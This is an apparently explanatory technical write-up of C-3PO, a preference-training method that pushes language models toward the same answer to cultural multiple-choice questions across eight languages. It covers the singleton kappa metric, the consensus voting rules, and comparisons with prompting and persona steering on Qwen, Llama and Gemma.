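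For each base question, they drew items until the options together covered all eight countries. This produced 1,980 items per language from 393 base questions, or 15,840 prompts in total. All items from one base question went into the same part of the data, so no test question appears in training. The test part has 79 base questions and 391 items per language, or 3,128 prompts.

Each item has only four options, so it cannot include an answer from every country. In the example about snacks, only two of the eight countries, Algeria and Greece, have an answer among the options. A model with a Mexican persona would have to choose another country's snack, and that choice would count towards agreement as much as any other.

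The researchers checked the quality of the data by having a newer model, GPT-5.4, judge 240 samples, 30 in each language. They reviewed by hand everything it rejected and a random 5% of what it accepted. GPT-5.2 failed to remove the country in 1.67% of the samples, and 7.08% had minor discrepancies in the translated options.

Those are rates for a single language version, but agreement depends on all eight. If the translation errors were independent, about 44% of items would have a discrepancy in at least one language. The real share is probably lower, because an option that is hard to translate into one language is often hard to translate into others. Many discrepancies also wouldn't change the model's choice. Still, some of the disagreement between languages may come from the translations.

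### Soft and hard consistency

The simplest measures count matching answers. For $N$ items and $n$ languages, let $a_{il}$ be the model's answer to item $i$ in language $l$. Soft consistency is the share of language pairs that agree, and hard consistency is the share of items on which all the languages agree:

$$\text{Soft}=\frac{2}{Nn(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l<m}\mathbb{1}[a_{il}=a_{im}],\qquad \text{Hard}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_{i1}=\dots=a_{in}].$$

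The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers an item with A in five languages, B in two and C in one. The eight languages form 28 pairs, of which 10 agree on A and 1 on B, so soft consistency is 11/28, or 0.39. Hard consistency is 0. On the whole test set, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scores 0.686 on soft consistency and 0.355 on hard when the prompt contains no persona.

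Neither measure corrects for chance agreement. A model that picks one of four letters at random will give matching answers in a quarter of pairs, and one that always answers A is perfectly consistent.

### Fleiss's kappa

Joseph Fleiss introduced his kappa in 1971 to measure how far several raters agree beyond chance when they sort things into categories. Here each language is a rater and each option letter is a category. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of languages that choose letter $j$ for item $i$, then

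$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_o=\frac{1}{Nn(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1),\qquad P_e=\sum_{j}\left(\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i}n_{ij}\right)^{2}.$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, which is soft consistency in another form. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is the sum of the squares of each letter's share of all answers, and equals 0.25 if the model uses the four letters equally often. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

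The same letter can stand for different answers in different items, so A may be football in one and toast in the next. Chance agreement, $P_e$, therefore rises if a model favours certain letters, but not if it favours a certain country. A model that always gave the US answer, in every language, would have a kappa of 1 as long as those answers were spread over more than one letter.

Other researchers have also treated languages as raters. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does so for models that grade other models' output. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses only two categories, correct and incorrect, to measure whether a model solves the same problems in each language. Two different wrong answers then count as agreement, and the method needs an answer key, which neutral questions lack. (Another measure, RankC, compares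 rankings of the possible answers instead of only the top choice.)

### Invalid answers and κ_S

Models sometimes reply with something other than one of the four letters. Dropping those replies makes agreement look higher than it is. In the example above, suppose the model gives an invalid answer in the eighth language instead of C. If researchers drop it, seven languages remain, and 11 of their 21 pairs agree. Soft consistency rises from 0.39 to 0.52 because the model failed in one language.

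Dropping the whole item also inflates the score if the model tends to give invalid answers to the same questions it answers differently across languages. A shared category for invalid answers would be no better, because invalid answers in two languages would count as agreement.

Resck and colleagues instead give every invalid answer a category of its own, called a singleton. Their measure, Singleton Fleiss's kappa or $\kappa_S$, extends the set of valid letters $\mathcal{V}$ with the set of singletons $\mathcal{U}$ and otherwise keeps Fleiss's formulas:

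$$\kappa_S=\frac{P_o^S-P_e^S}{1-P_e^S},\qquad P_o^S=\frac{1}{Nn(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}\cup\mathcal{U}}n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1),\qquad P_e^S=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}\cup\mathcal{U}}\left(\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_i n_{ij}\right)^2.$$

A singleton occurs once, so it adds $1\times 0=0$ to the observed agreement, while the pairs it belongs to stay in the denominator. The example therefore keeps its score of 11/28. If every answer in the test is the same letter, the formula divides by zero, so the researchers set $\kappa_S$ to 0.

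Training with C-3PO made invalid answers more common in Llama 3.1 8B, and the paper's error metric rose from 0.028 to 0.118. Ignoring these answers would probably have made the method look better than it is.

### The convergence theorem

Singletons slightly raise the expected agreement. Each makes up $1/(Nn)$ of all answers. If a proportion $\epsilon$ of answers is invalid, there are $\epsilon Nn$ singletons, and their squared shares add up to $\epsilon/(Nn)$. Resck and colleagues prove that $\kappa_S$ therefore approaches the ordinary kappa for valid categories as the number of items grows, with

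$$0\le\kappa-\kappa_S\le\frac{\epsilon}{Nn\,(1-P_e^S)^2}.$$

This gap is tiny in practice. With 3,128 answers, chance agreement of 0.25 and 5% of answers invalid, it is at most 0.00003.

The kappa in this theorem keeps all $Nn$ answers in its denominators, so it already counts each invalid one as a disagreement, unlike the kappa researchers would get by dropping invalid answers. This definition protects against inflated scores. The theorem shows only that singletons barely change the correction for chance.

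Resck and colleagues call $\kappa_S$ "mathematically resilient to hallucinations", but that resilience covers only answers outside the four options. If a model invents a reason to choose B, its answer counts like any other B. The theorem compares two formulas on the same data, so it also does not show that 79 base questions are enough for a reliable estimate.

### Higher raw agreement, lower κ_S

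Gemma's score shows how the correction works. Its raw agreement of 0.686 and chance agreement of about 0.25 give

$$\kappa_S\approx\frac{0.686-0.25}{1-0.25}\approx 0.581,$$

so Gemma gets 58% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

For Llama 3.1 8B, correcting for chance agreement reverses the order of C-3PO and few-shot prompting. The few-shot prompt puts sixteen worked examples before the question that show the same answer to the same question in every language. The chance agreement in the table can be calculated from the other two columns as $P_e=(P_o-\kappa_S)/(1-\kappa_S)$.

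| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 0.626 | 0.34 | 0.436 |
| C-3PO | 0.615 | 0.25 | 0.484 |

Few-shot prompting has slightly higher raw agreement, but only because Llama's answers are concentrated on fewer letters. A chance agreement of 0.34 would result if one letter made up half of all answers and the other three split the rest equally. Both methods were tested on the same items, so the questions cannot explain the difference. The researchers had varied the correct letters in their examples to prevent this concentration.

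The evidence given for this explanation is mode frequency, the average share of languages that choose an item's most common answer. This evidence is weak because mode frequency also rises when languages really do agree. The agreement expected by chance is more informative.

The correction doesn't remove every effect of option order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, favour certain positions more strongly outside English. If a model leans towards A in Greek and D in Korean, its answers will differ for reasons unrelated to culture. $\kappa_S$ counts this as inconsistency, since $P_e$ pools the letters from all languages. Veselovsky and colleagues reduced the problem by asking every question in both orders, but Resck and colleagues report no such check.

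### Limits of the questions and the score

The 391 test items provide less evidence than 391 independent questions would, because about five of them come from each base question. Resck and colleagues account for this by resampling whole base questions when they estimate uncertainty. For Llama on all eight languages, the standard deviation of $\kappa_S$ is as high as 0.031, or a margin of about 0.06 either way. The gap between few-shot prompting and C-3PO is 0.048, which is smaller than that margin, although a direct comparison on the same questions would have a narrower one.

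Translation errors can distort comparisons between languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that an apparent gap between languages on a mathematics benchmark mostly disappeared once they dealt with translation errors and details of the scoring. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) linked such errors to lower accuracy, even after accounting for whether the model answered the English original correctly. The C-3PO test set uses the same translations for every method, so differences between methods are more reliable than differences between languages.

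$\kappa_S$ compares answers only with one another, so pairing each language with one country doesn't affect it. The pairing matters only when researchers try to explain a disagreement.

$\kappa_S$ also does not measure whether answers are correct or fit the persona. To separate consistency from accuracy, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) proposes testing whether one method is still more consistent than another after controlling for how many of the two answers in a pair are correct. Researchers could do the same for personas by controlling for whether each answer matches the persona's country.

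The scores above for Gemma and Llama come from prompts without a persona, where adapting to the language may be appropriate. They therefore mix reasonable localisation with the inconsistency that Resck and colleagues define. When the prompt stated a nationality, Gemma's $\kappa_S$ averaged 0.618 over the eight personas, so most of the disagreement remained.

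## How consensus-driven preference training works

A neutral question has no answer key, so Cross-lingual Cultural Consistent Preference Optimisation (C-3PO) chooses the preferred answer from the model's own responses, without human labelling. Resck and colleagues ask the model the same question in eight languages, find the answer it gives in the most languages, and train it to prefer that answer in all eight.

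### Choosing the consensus answer

The training set has 1,394 multiple-choice questions in each language, built from 275 base questions. Each prompt contains the neutral question and its four options, but no persona. The model always picks the most probable next token, so its answers don't vary by chance.

Each valid answer counts as one vote for its letter. The translated options keep their letters, so B means the same thing in Greek as in Korean. A letter becomes the consensus answer if it has more votes than any other and at least two languages chose it. If there is no consensus, the question is left out of the training data.

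Nearly all the dropped questions must be ties, because a single vote can win outright only if the other seven answers are invalid. When all eight answers are valid, a winner needs at least three votes, so the "consensus" can be an answer that the model gave in only three of the eight languages.

Because the training prompts leave out the persona, the method can be used without knowing the Mexican or Korean answer. But the argument for consistency covers only prompts that state an identity, and Resck and colleagues train the model on prompts that don't. Training treats every local answer that loses the vote as an error, and nothing in the data rewards the model for adapting to an anonymous user. The method relies on the model learning to ignore the prompt language and still doing so when a persona is present.

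### One question and its eight pairs

In an invented example, the question is "What do people usually drink with dinner?" and the options are A (water), B (cola), C (tea) and D (wine). The model answers A in English, Chinese, Indonesian and Persian, B in Spanish and Korean, and C in Arabic. In Greek it writes a sentence about how much families differ instead of choosing an option, so that answer is invalid. A wins with four votes, against two for B and one for C.

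C-3PO then builds one preference pair per language, always with A as the preferred answer:

| Language | Original answer | Preferred | Rejected | Source of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | A | A | D | Random draw from B, C and D |
| Chinese | A | A | B | Random draw from B, C and D |
| Indonesian | A | A | C | Random draw from B, C and D |
| Persian | A | A | D | Random draw from B, C and D |
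| Spanish | B | A | B | The model's own answer |
| Korean | B | A | B | The model's own answer |
| Arabic | C | A | C | The model's own answer |
| Greek | Invalid | A | The invalid reply | The model's own answer |

The last four pairs correct the model by rejecting its own answer. This targets a mistake the model actually makes, whereas a random wrong option might be one it would never have chosen. In the first four languages the model makes no mistake, so the method draws one of the other options to reject, and these pairs reinforce the answer the model already gives.

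DPO measures change relative to the original model, so its loss gives all eight pairs the same weight at the start, whether or not they correct anything. Training can also shift the model toward the preferred answer without changing the answer it gives. If B was three times as likely as A in Spanish, training has to shift that ratio more than threefold before the model answers A.

The random draws also have a weakness. The English pair teaches the model to prefer water to wine, but if cola was a close second in English, the pair does not directly widen the gap between water and cola.

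### Balancing the languages

Some languages disagree with the consensus much more often than others. If the training data kept every question, the preferred answer would mostly come from English, and many of the corrections would apply to languages such as Greek and Persian. Resck and colleagues therefore undersample the data, dropping some questions so that each language agrees with the consensus about equally often and the corrections are spread more fairly across languages. Each remaining question still contributes all eight of its pairs.

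| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a consensus, of 1,394 | 1,242 | 1,265 | 1,326 |
| Questions left after undersampling | 1,056 | 989 | 1,140 |
| Of these, already the same in all eight languages | 112 | 248 | 525 |
| Preference pairs | 8,448 | 7,912 | 9,120 |
| Pairs that correct the model | 2,733 (32%) | 2,014 (25%) | 1,487 (16%) |
| Fewest corrections in a language | 278 (Spanish) | 222 (Spanish) | 162 (English, Spanish) |
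| Most corrections in a language | 502 (Greek) | 273 (Persian) | 206 (Korean) |

Most of the training data therefore reinforces answers the model already gives. For Gemma, almost half of the remaining questions contain no disagreement.

The balancing works well for Llama and less well for Qwen, the smallest of the three. Among Qwen's remaining questions, the English answer matches the consensus 775 times and the Greek answer only 554 times. Undersampling happens after the vote, so it affects which questions stay in the data but not which answer wins.

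### Batches and settings

Each training batch holds one question in all eight languages, because Resck and colleagues want every update to pull the languages towards the same answer together. A batch made up mostly of Persian pairs, for example, could change the model in ways that the next batch partly undoes. The loss adds up the eight pairs separately and has no term that compares languages, so the languages are linked only through the shared preferred answer and the shared weights.

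The researchers train with DPO and low-rank adaptation, with $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They add up the gradients from four batches before each update, so each update on a single device uses four questions, or 32 pairs. For each model, they tried ranks of 8, 16 and 32 for the added matrices, and one, three and five passes through the data. They trained each of the nine combinations once and kept the one with the highest $\kappa_S$ on 195 validation questions. The best combination was rank 8 and five passes for Qwen, rank 32 and five passes for Llama, and rank 32 and three passes for Gemma.

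The search's only criterion was consistency, so it would have chosen a setting with a slightly higher $\kappa_S$ even if that setting damaged persona adherence or cultural knowledge.

### Agreement and truth

Voting across languages makes most sense for factual questions. CALM, the earlier method by Wang and colleagues, also trains the model towards the most common answer, on the assumption that the model is most confident in that answer and so more likely to be correct.

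*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) offers some support for this. It examines 11,401 cases in which a model gave the same answer to a reasoning or science question in two languages. Only 225 of those answers (1.97%) were wrong. However, comparing answers could not reveal these errors, and the count covers only shared errors on questions that the model got right in at least two other languages. Including errors common to nearly every language would raise the figure.

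The vote is less reliable on hard questions. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in 17 languages. With four languages chosen at random, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy averaged 41.5% in a single language and 51.7% by majority vote. At least one of the four answers was right 70.0% of the time, so the majority answer was often wrong when a correct one was available. Much of that 70% is luck, since four random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 68% of the time. A majority vote over four English answers did slightly better than one across four languages, at 53.6%.

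Since C-3PO's neutral questions have no correct answer, even a perfect vote on them can only show which answer the model gives most widely.

### Eight languages, but not eight independent voters

A majority is more informative when the voters make their mistakes independently. As a rough guide from survey statistics, averaging $n$ voters whose errors have a correlation of $r$ is worth as much as averaging

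$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With eight languages and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8 voters.

The real correlation between languages is unknown, but there is reason to expect it to be substantial. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two different models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Two languages in one model have more in common than two models do, because they share the same weights and training text.

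How far knowledge passes between languages inside a model is less clear. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked what the open model OLMo-7B could recall in twelve languages over the course of its training. Whether the model could recall a fact depended largely on how often the fact appeared in the training text. The model could sometimes recall a fact in a language where it was rare because it was common in English, but only for certain kinds of fact, mostly those involving names. In such cases, the second language's vote is not independent of the English one.

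An experiment with Persian found even less transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text with selected facts removed. Under the strictest removal, most facts the model knew in English did not carry over into Persian, and hardly any facts about Persian culture did. This suggests that a Persian answer draws mainly on Persian text, which would make it a more independent vote. But the model had only 572 million weights, about a fifth as many as the smallest model trained with C-3PO. Persian and English texts can also contain the same mistake or the same American default, even if nothing transfers inside the model.

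### Agreement and neutrality

A plurality vote favours any default answer that the languages share. Suppose the four options are the American, Mexican, Korean and Greek answers to a question. The model gives the local answer in Spanish, Korean and Greek, and the American answer by default in the other five languages. The American answer wins with five votes, while the three local answers get one each because they differ from one another. C-3PO would then train the model to give the American answer in Spanish, Korean and Greek as well.

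This risk is realistic because Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models lean towards US answers in languages other than English. They also found that this lean is stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, and C-3PO starts from instruction-trained models.

American answers become the consensus most often, making up 14.3% of consensus answers for Qwen, 13.7% for Llama and 17.3% for Gemma. China is second for Qwen (11.8%) and Llama (10.0%), and South Korea is second for Gemma (10.1%). Some of the American lead may come from how often an American answer was among the options. Resck and colleagues balance the languages but acknowledge that it is still unclear whose values the consensus reflects.

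A model's preference for a particular answer letter could also affect the vote. If the model leans towards A in every language when unsure, it can produce a consensus on A regardless of which drink or sport A stands for.

### Other ways to choose the consensus

Resck and colleagues tested several other rules. The simplest is a strict majority, which requires the same answer in at least five of the eight languages. This rule would exclude the question about drinks, because water has only four votes. It avoids training on answers given in half the languages or fewer, but it also removes many of the questions on which the languages disagree most.

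The soft vote uses more of the model's output. A plain vote treats an answer the model gave with a probability of 40% the same as one it gave with 85%. The soft vote instead reads the probabilities of all four letters at the point where the model writes its answer, rescales them to add up to one, and averages them across languages. With $p_l(o)$ for the probability of option $o$ in language $l$, the score of an option is

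$$s(o)=\frac{\sum_l w_l\,p_l(o)}{\sum_l w_l},$$

and the option with the highest score becomes the consensus. In the basic soft vote every weight $w_l$ is 1.

Confidence weighting gives more influence to languages in which the model is surer of its answer. It sets

$$w_l=1-\frac{H(p_l)}{\log 4},\qquad H(p_l)=-\sum_o p_l(o)\log p_l(o).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The weight is 0 when all four options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain.

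These rules can pick a different winner from the plain vote. They skip any question for which some language gives no letter at all, so suppose that the model now answers B in Greek. The probabilities are invented:

| Languages | A | B | C | D | Confidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, Indonesian, Persian | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Spanish, Korean, Greek | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
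| Arabic | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A still wins the plain vote, four to three. B wins the soft vote, with an average probability of 0.53 against 0.24, because A leads only narrowly in its four languages. Confidence weighting widens B's lead from 0.29 to 0.59.

Two further changes build on the weighted vote. The first, hard negatives, replaces the random rejected answers with the model's second choice in that language. In Spanish, where the model already answers B and ranks A second, the rejected answer would be A. The second, the margin gate, drops questions on which the two leading options score within 0.15 of each other, since the model has no clear preference there. The researchers added these parts one at a time, so the last version includes all of them.

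The rules leave quite different amounts of training data:

| Rule | Questions dropped (Qwen / Llama / Gemma) | Pairs left after undersampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 141 / 120 / 76 | 8,392 / 8,504 / 8,704 |
| Strict majority | 465 / 351 / 197 | 5,384 / 6,344 / 7,624 |
| Soft vote | 0 / 0 / 0 | 9,712 / 9,584 / 9,680 |
| Soft vote with all additions | 278 / 246 / 141 | 7,072 / 7,448 / 8,144 |

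The plurality figures differ a little from those given earlier because Resck and colleagues rebuilt the data and retrained C-3PO for this comparison.

Soft votes assume that a higher probability means a better-founded answer. But a model may assign higher probabilities in the languages most common in its training data, and confidence weighting would then favor English. None of these rules made the models significantly more consistent than the plurality vote, but the version with all the additions reduced the damage that C-3PO did to Llama's cultural knowledge.

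## Experiments comparing consensus training with prompts and steering

C-3PO is worth its drawbacks only if it makes a model more consistent than a prompt or a steering vector can. Resck and colleagues compared the three methods on their 391 test items, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-27B. These models date from 2024 and, at 3 to 27 billion weights, are small compared with the leading models of 2026. The researchers needed models with public weights because both steering and this kind of training require access to a model's internals.

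### The three baselines

The simplest baseline is the persona prompt, which the researchers ran for eight nationalities in eight languages, for a total of 25,024 prompts per model. They calculated κ_S (agreement between languages, corrected for chance) separately for each nationality, so they compared a Mexican persona's answers in Korean with its answers in Greek, but not with an Iranian persona's answers.

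The few-shot prompt contains no persona. Its sixteen worked examples are two questions, each shown in all eight languages with the same answer, so the prompt demonstrates the behaviour that C-3PO trains. But two questions can show at most two of the four answer letters, which may be one reason Llama's answers bunched on a few letters under this prompt. Qwen's answers also bunched, though less than Llama's, and Qwen's chance agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.29 as a result.

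Persona steering also leaves the persona out of the prompt, but is meant to reproduce its effect inside the model. The researchers computed one vector for each language and nationality, at the last token of the prompt. They tested six strengths (0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0) with five sets of layers (early, middle, late, all, and layers 20 to 29), for a total of thirty combinations per model. In Llama, which has layers 0 to 31, "early" means layers 5 to 14, "middle" 15 to 24 and "late" 25 to 31.

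C-3PO had an advantage over these baselines because it was trained on 275 base questions in the same format as the test, while the few-shot prompt contained two questions and the persona prompt none. The persona prompt also used one fixed wording, which didn't mention the language of the question.

### Scores without a persona and with one

The table shows κ_S over all eight languages. The columns for steering, the persona prompt, and C-3PO with a persona show averages over the eight nationalities.

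| Model | Untrained | Few-shot | Steering | Persona prompt | C-3PO | C-3PO with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 | 0.351 | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.409 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.436 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.484 | 0.473 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.664 |

C-3PO scores higher than every baseline in all three models. Without a persona, it scores higher than the untrained model by 0.096 for Qwen, 0.075 for Llama and 0.077 for Gemma. The share of items that the model answers the same way in all eight languages rises from 9% to 15% for Qwen, from 18% to 25% for Llama and from 36% to 48% for Gemma.

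Those gains come from prompts without a persona, where the answers need not agree. In the more relevant comparison, which gives the same persona prompt to the untrained and trained models, the gain is 0.085 for Qwen, 0.049 for Llama and 0.046 for Gemma. Training still helps, but for the two larger models the gain is more than a third smaller than without a persona. Even after training, Gemma with a stated nationality gives the same answer in all eight languages on only 46% of the items, up from 39%.

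Adding a persona to the trained Llama model lowered the average slightly, from 0.484 to 0.473. Invalid answers may be part of the reason, because the paper's error metric also rose, from 0.118 to 0.146.

The few-shot prompt improved consistency most in Qwen and slightly reduced it in Gemma. The persona prompt raised consistency by only 0.015 in Qwen and Llama but by 0.037 in Gemma, which Resck and colleagues attribute to larger models following instructions better. Three models from three companies are too few to establish that trend. If it holds, a plain persona prompt would improve consistency more in today's leading models than in any of these three, leaving less for training to correct.

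### The best single persona

Scores varied widely by the persona's nationality, which the averages don't show. With the untrained Qwen, the persona prompt scored 0.360 for an American but 0.295 for an Indonesian, lower than with no persona. Llama showed the same pattern, with 0.468 for the American persona and 0.396 for the Indonesian one. In Gemma, the South Korean persona scored highest (0.642) and the Mexican one lowest (0.593).

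The American persona's lead in the two smaller models fits their lean towards American answers. If a model already gives the American answer in most languages, an American persona needs to change little, whereas an Indonesian persona has to override the default in every language. The Indonesian persona may work in some languages and fail in others, which would make the answers agree less than before.

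Resck and colleagues also report scores for four smaller groups of languages. The higher-resource group, for which a lot of text exists online, consists of English, Chinese and Spanish, and the lower-resource group of the other five. The Indo-European group consists of English, Spanish, Persian and Greek, and the last group of the remaining four. With all eight languages together, this makes five groups and fifteen cells over the three models. In four of the fifteen, the best single persona prompt beats C-3PO without a persona:

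| Model and languages | Best persona | Persona prompt | C-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, higher-resource | United States | 0.551 | 0.532 |
| Llama, Indo-European | Greece | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| Gemma, higher-resource | Iran | 0.684 | 0.661 |
| Gemma, Indo-European | United States | 0.679 | 0.674 |

These exceptions do little to weaken the case for C-3PO. The largest margin is 0.023, well within the uncertainty of the scores, and picking the best of eight personas after seeing the results makes prompting look better than it is. Users also have only their own nationality, so they can't pick the one that makes the model most consistent.

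### Whether steering had a fair trial

Steering hardly changed the scores. Its average was within 0.003 of the untrained score in all three models, and the nationality made almost no difference. In Qwen, the eight steered scores range from 0.304 to 0.311, while the persona prompt's range from 0.295 to 0.360. A vector that had the same effect as the prompt should have reproduced that spread, including the low scores. These vectors evidently did not, so their scores are poor evidence of how a working persona vector would affect consistency.

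Resck and colleagues may have set the steering strength too low. They stopped at 1.0, while Veselovsky and colleagues, whose method they follow, tried strengths up to 2 and used 2 when steering stories. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) tested fifteen strengths across all 48 layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B. German and Spanish needed late layers and strong vectors, while Bulgarian needed milder ones. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language a model writes in, also reports that later layers need more strength, but it rescales its vectors to a standard length, so its strength values are not comparable with those above.

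But even with the limit of 1.0, the search covered strong steering, because Resck and colleagues added their vectors at seven or more layers at once, whereas Veselovsky and colleagues added theirs at one layer at a time. Activations carry over from each layer to the next, so the vector for layer 20 already contains much of the difference that the persona had made by layer 19, and adding both vectors counts that difference twice. Very roughly, a strength of 0.1 at each of ten layers changes the activations about as much as a strength of 1 at one layer. However, the search left out steering at a single layer, which had worked before.

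Taking the steering vector from the last token of the prompt is another possible weakness. The models had to answer in JSON, so they wrote a bracket first and the answer letter several tokens later. The vector may therefore contain little about which letter to choose. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, which a vector of constant strength can't imitate.

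Resck and colleagues also do not report which of the thirty combinations they chose for each model. If most combinations made the answers less consistent, choosing the one with the highest κ_S would have meant choosing the weakest steering, and steering at a strength of 0.01 is almost the same as no steering.

Better tuning might not have made steering work. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered several models on questions like BLEnD's and gained less than half a percentage point on average. The safest steering strength they tried was 1. However, their vectors represented languages rather than nationalities. In Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues' *YaPO* (2026), averaged vectors made a small Gemma model much more accurate about Portuguese-speaking countries and slightly less accurate about Morocco. Because results vary this much, the failure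 of one set of vectors is weak evidence that steering is generally worse than training.

Manev also compared steering with DPO and with a persona prompt, and the prompt performed best overall. This result differs from that of Resck and colleagues, probably because the goals were different. Manev wanted a model to answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, and a persona prompt describes something very close to that. The C-3PO experiments aimed for agreement between languages, which the persona prompt does not mention.

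### Lower-resource languages

Models give less consistent answers in languages with less text online. Resck and colleagues split the languages into two groups at about 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. (Indonesian, at 1.01%, is in the lower group because its share is much closer to Persian's 0.88% than to Spanish's 4.47%.) The table shows κ_S within each group, without a persona.

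| Model | Higher-resource, untrained | Lower-resource, untrained | Higher-resource, C-3PO | Lower-resource, C-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.461 | 0.271 | 0.580 | 0.364 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.469 | 0.392 | 0.532 | 0.468 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.625 | 0.565 | 0.661 | 0.657 |

C-3PO made answers more consistent in both higher- and lower-resource languages in every model. It nearly closed the gap between the two groups in Gemma, from 0.060 to 0.004, and narrowed it a little in Llama. In Qwen, the gap widened from 0.190 to 0.216 because the higher-resource languages gained more. Users of Greek or Persian therefore get more consistent answers from Qwen after training, but fall further behind users of English.

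To find the cause, the researchers added languages to the comparison one at a time. When they started with the best-resourced languages, each addition lowered Qwen's consistency, and when they started with the least-resourced, each addition raised it. Both results show only that the better-resourced languages agree more with one another, so they don't justify the researchers' conclusion that scarce resources are the main cause. If three languages agree well with one another and five agree poorly, adding the five to the three must lower the average and adding the three to the five must raise it, whatever the reason for the difference.

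Eight languages are too few to tell which of the possible reasons is correct. English, Chinese and Spanish have more text than the other five, but they may also have better translations in the test set, and checking thirty samples per language was not enough to find out. Developers also give some languages more attention than others after the initial training. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, but only two of them are among the eight tested here.

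One result suggests that resources don't fully explain how much languages agree. Two of the four Indo-European languages are in the higher-resource group, compared with only one of the other four, so if resources were the full explanation, the Indo-European languages should agree more. They do in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen they agree much less, at 0.244 against 0.355 for the other four. Greek is probably the reason, since it needed far more corrections than any other language in Qwen's training data. A convincing test would vary the amount of Greek text in a model's training and hold everything else fixed, or compare dozens of languages instead of eight.

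### Answers without options

Real users don't give a model four options, so Resck and colleagues also asked the test set's 79 base questions without options and had the models answer with a short phrase. They did not train the models further, so this tested whether training on multiple choice carries over to free answers.

To compute κ_S, they had to decide when phrases in different languages mean the same thing. They used fixed rules to match each answer against lists of known answers. The first list was the question's own options in the language of the reply, and the last was a list of 2,364 concepts drawn from all the questions. At the most lenient scoring level, which is their main one, two answers outside the list also match if they are identical apart from accents, capitalization and punctuation. Anything still unmatched counts as a disagreement.

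| Model | Untrained | C-3PO | Untrained with persona | C-3PO with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.085* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.111 | 0.140 | 0.132 | 0.143 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.237 | 0.283* | 0.327 | 0.366* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over the untrained model with the same kind of prompt. Three of the six comparisons in the table are significant. Including the smaller groups of languages, C-3PO improved consistency in 29 of 30 comparisons, 12 of them significantly. The exception was Gemma on the Indo-European languages without a persona, where the score fell from 0.309 to 0.303. The comparisons overlap heavily, because every group draws on the same eight languages and the same questions, so 29 of 30 is weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

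The scores are far lower than with multiple choice. Answers rarely match by chance when a model can write anything, so κ_S is close to the plain share of language pairs that agree. Gemma's score rose from about 24% to 28%, so nearly three quarters of the pairs still disagree. Part of this disagreement comes from the scoring rules, which may well count "congee" in one language and the equivalent of "rice porridge" in another as different answers. Relative to the untrained models, the gains are similar in size to those on multiple choice: 15% for written answers against 31% for multiple choice in Qwen, 26% against 18% in Llama, and 20% against 13% in Gemma.

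On free answers, the persona prompt improved Gemma more than C-3PO training did. The prompt raised the untrained model's score from 0.237 to 0.327, while training without a persona raised it to 0.283. On multiple choice, training helped more than the prompt. Combining the two gave the best results on both tests, so a developer who can train the model can benefit from using both. A developer who can't would get most of the improvement on free answers from the prompt alone.

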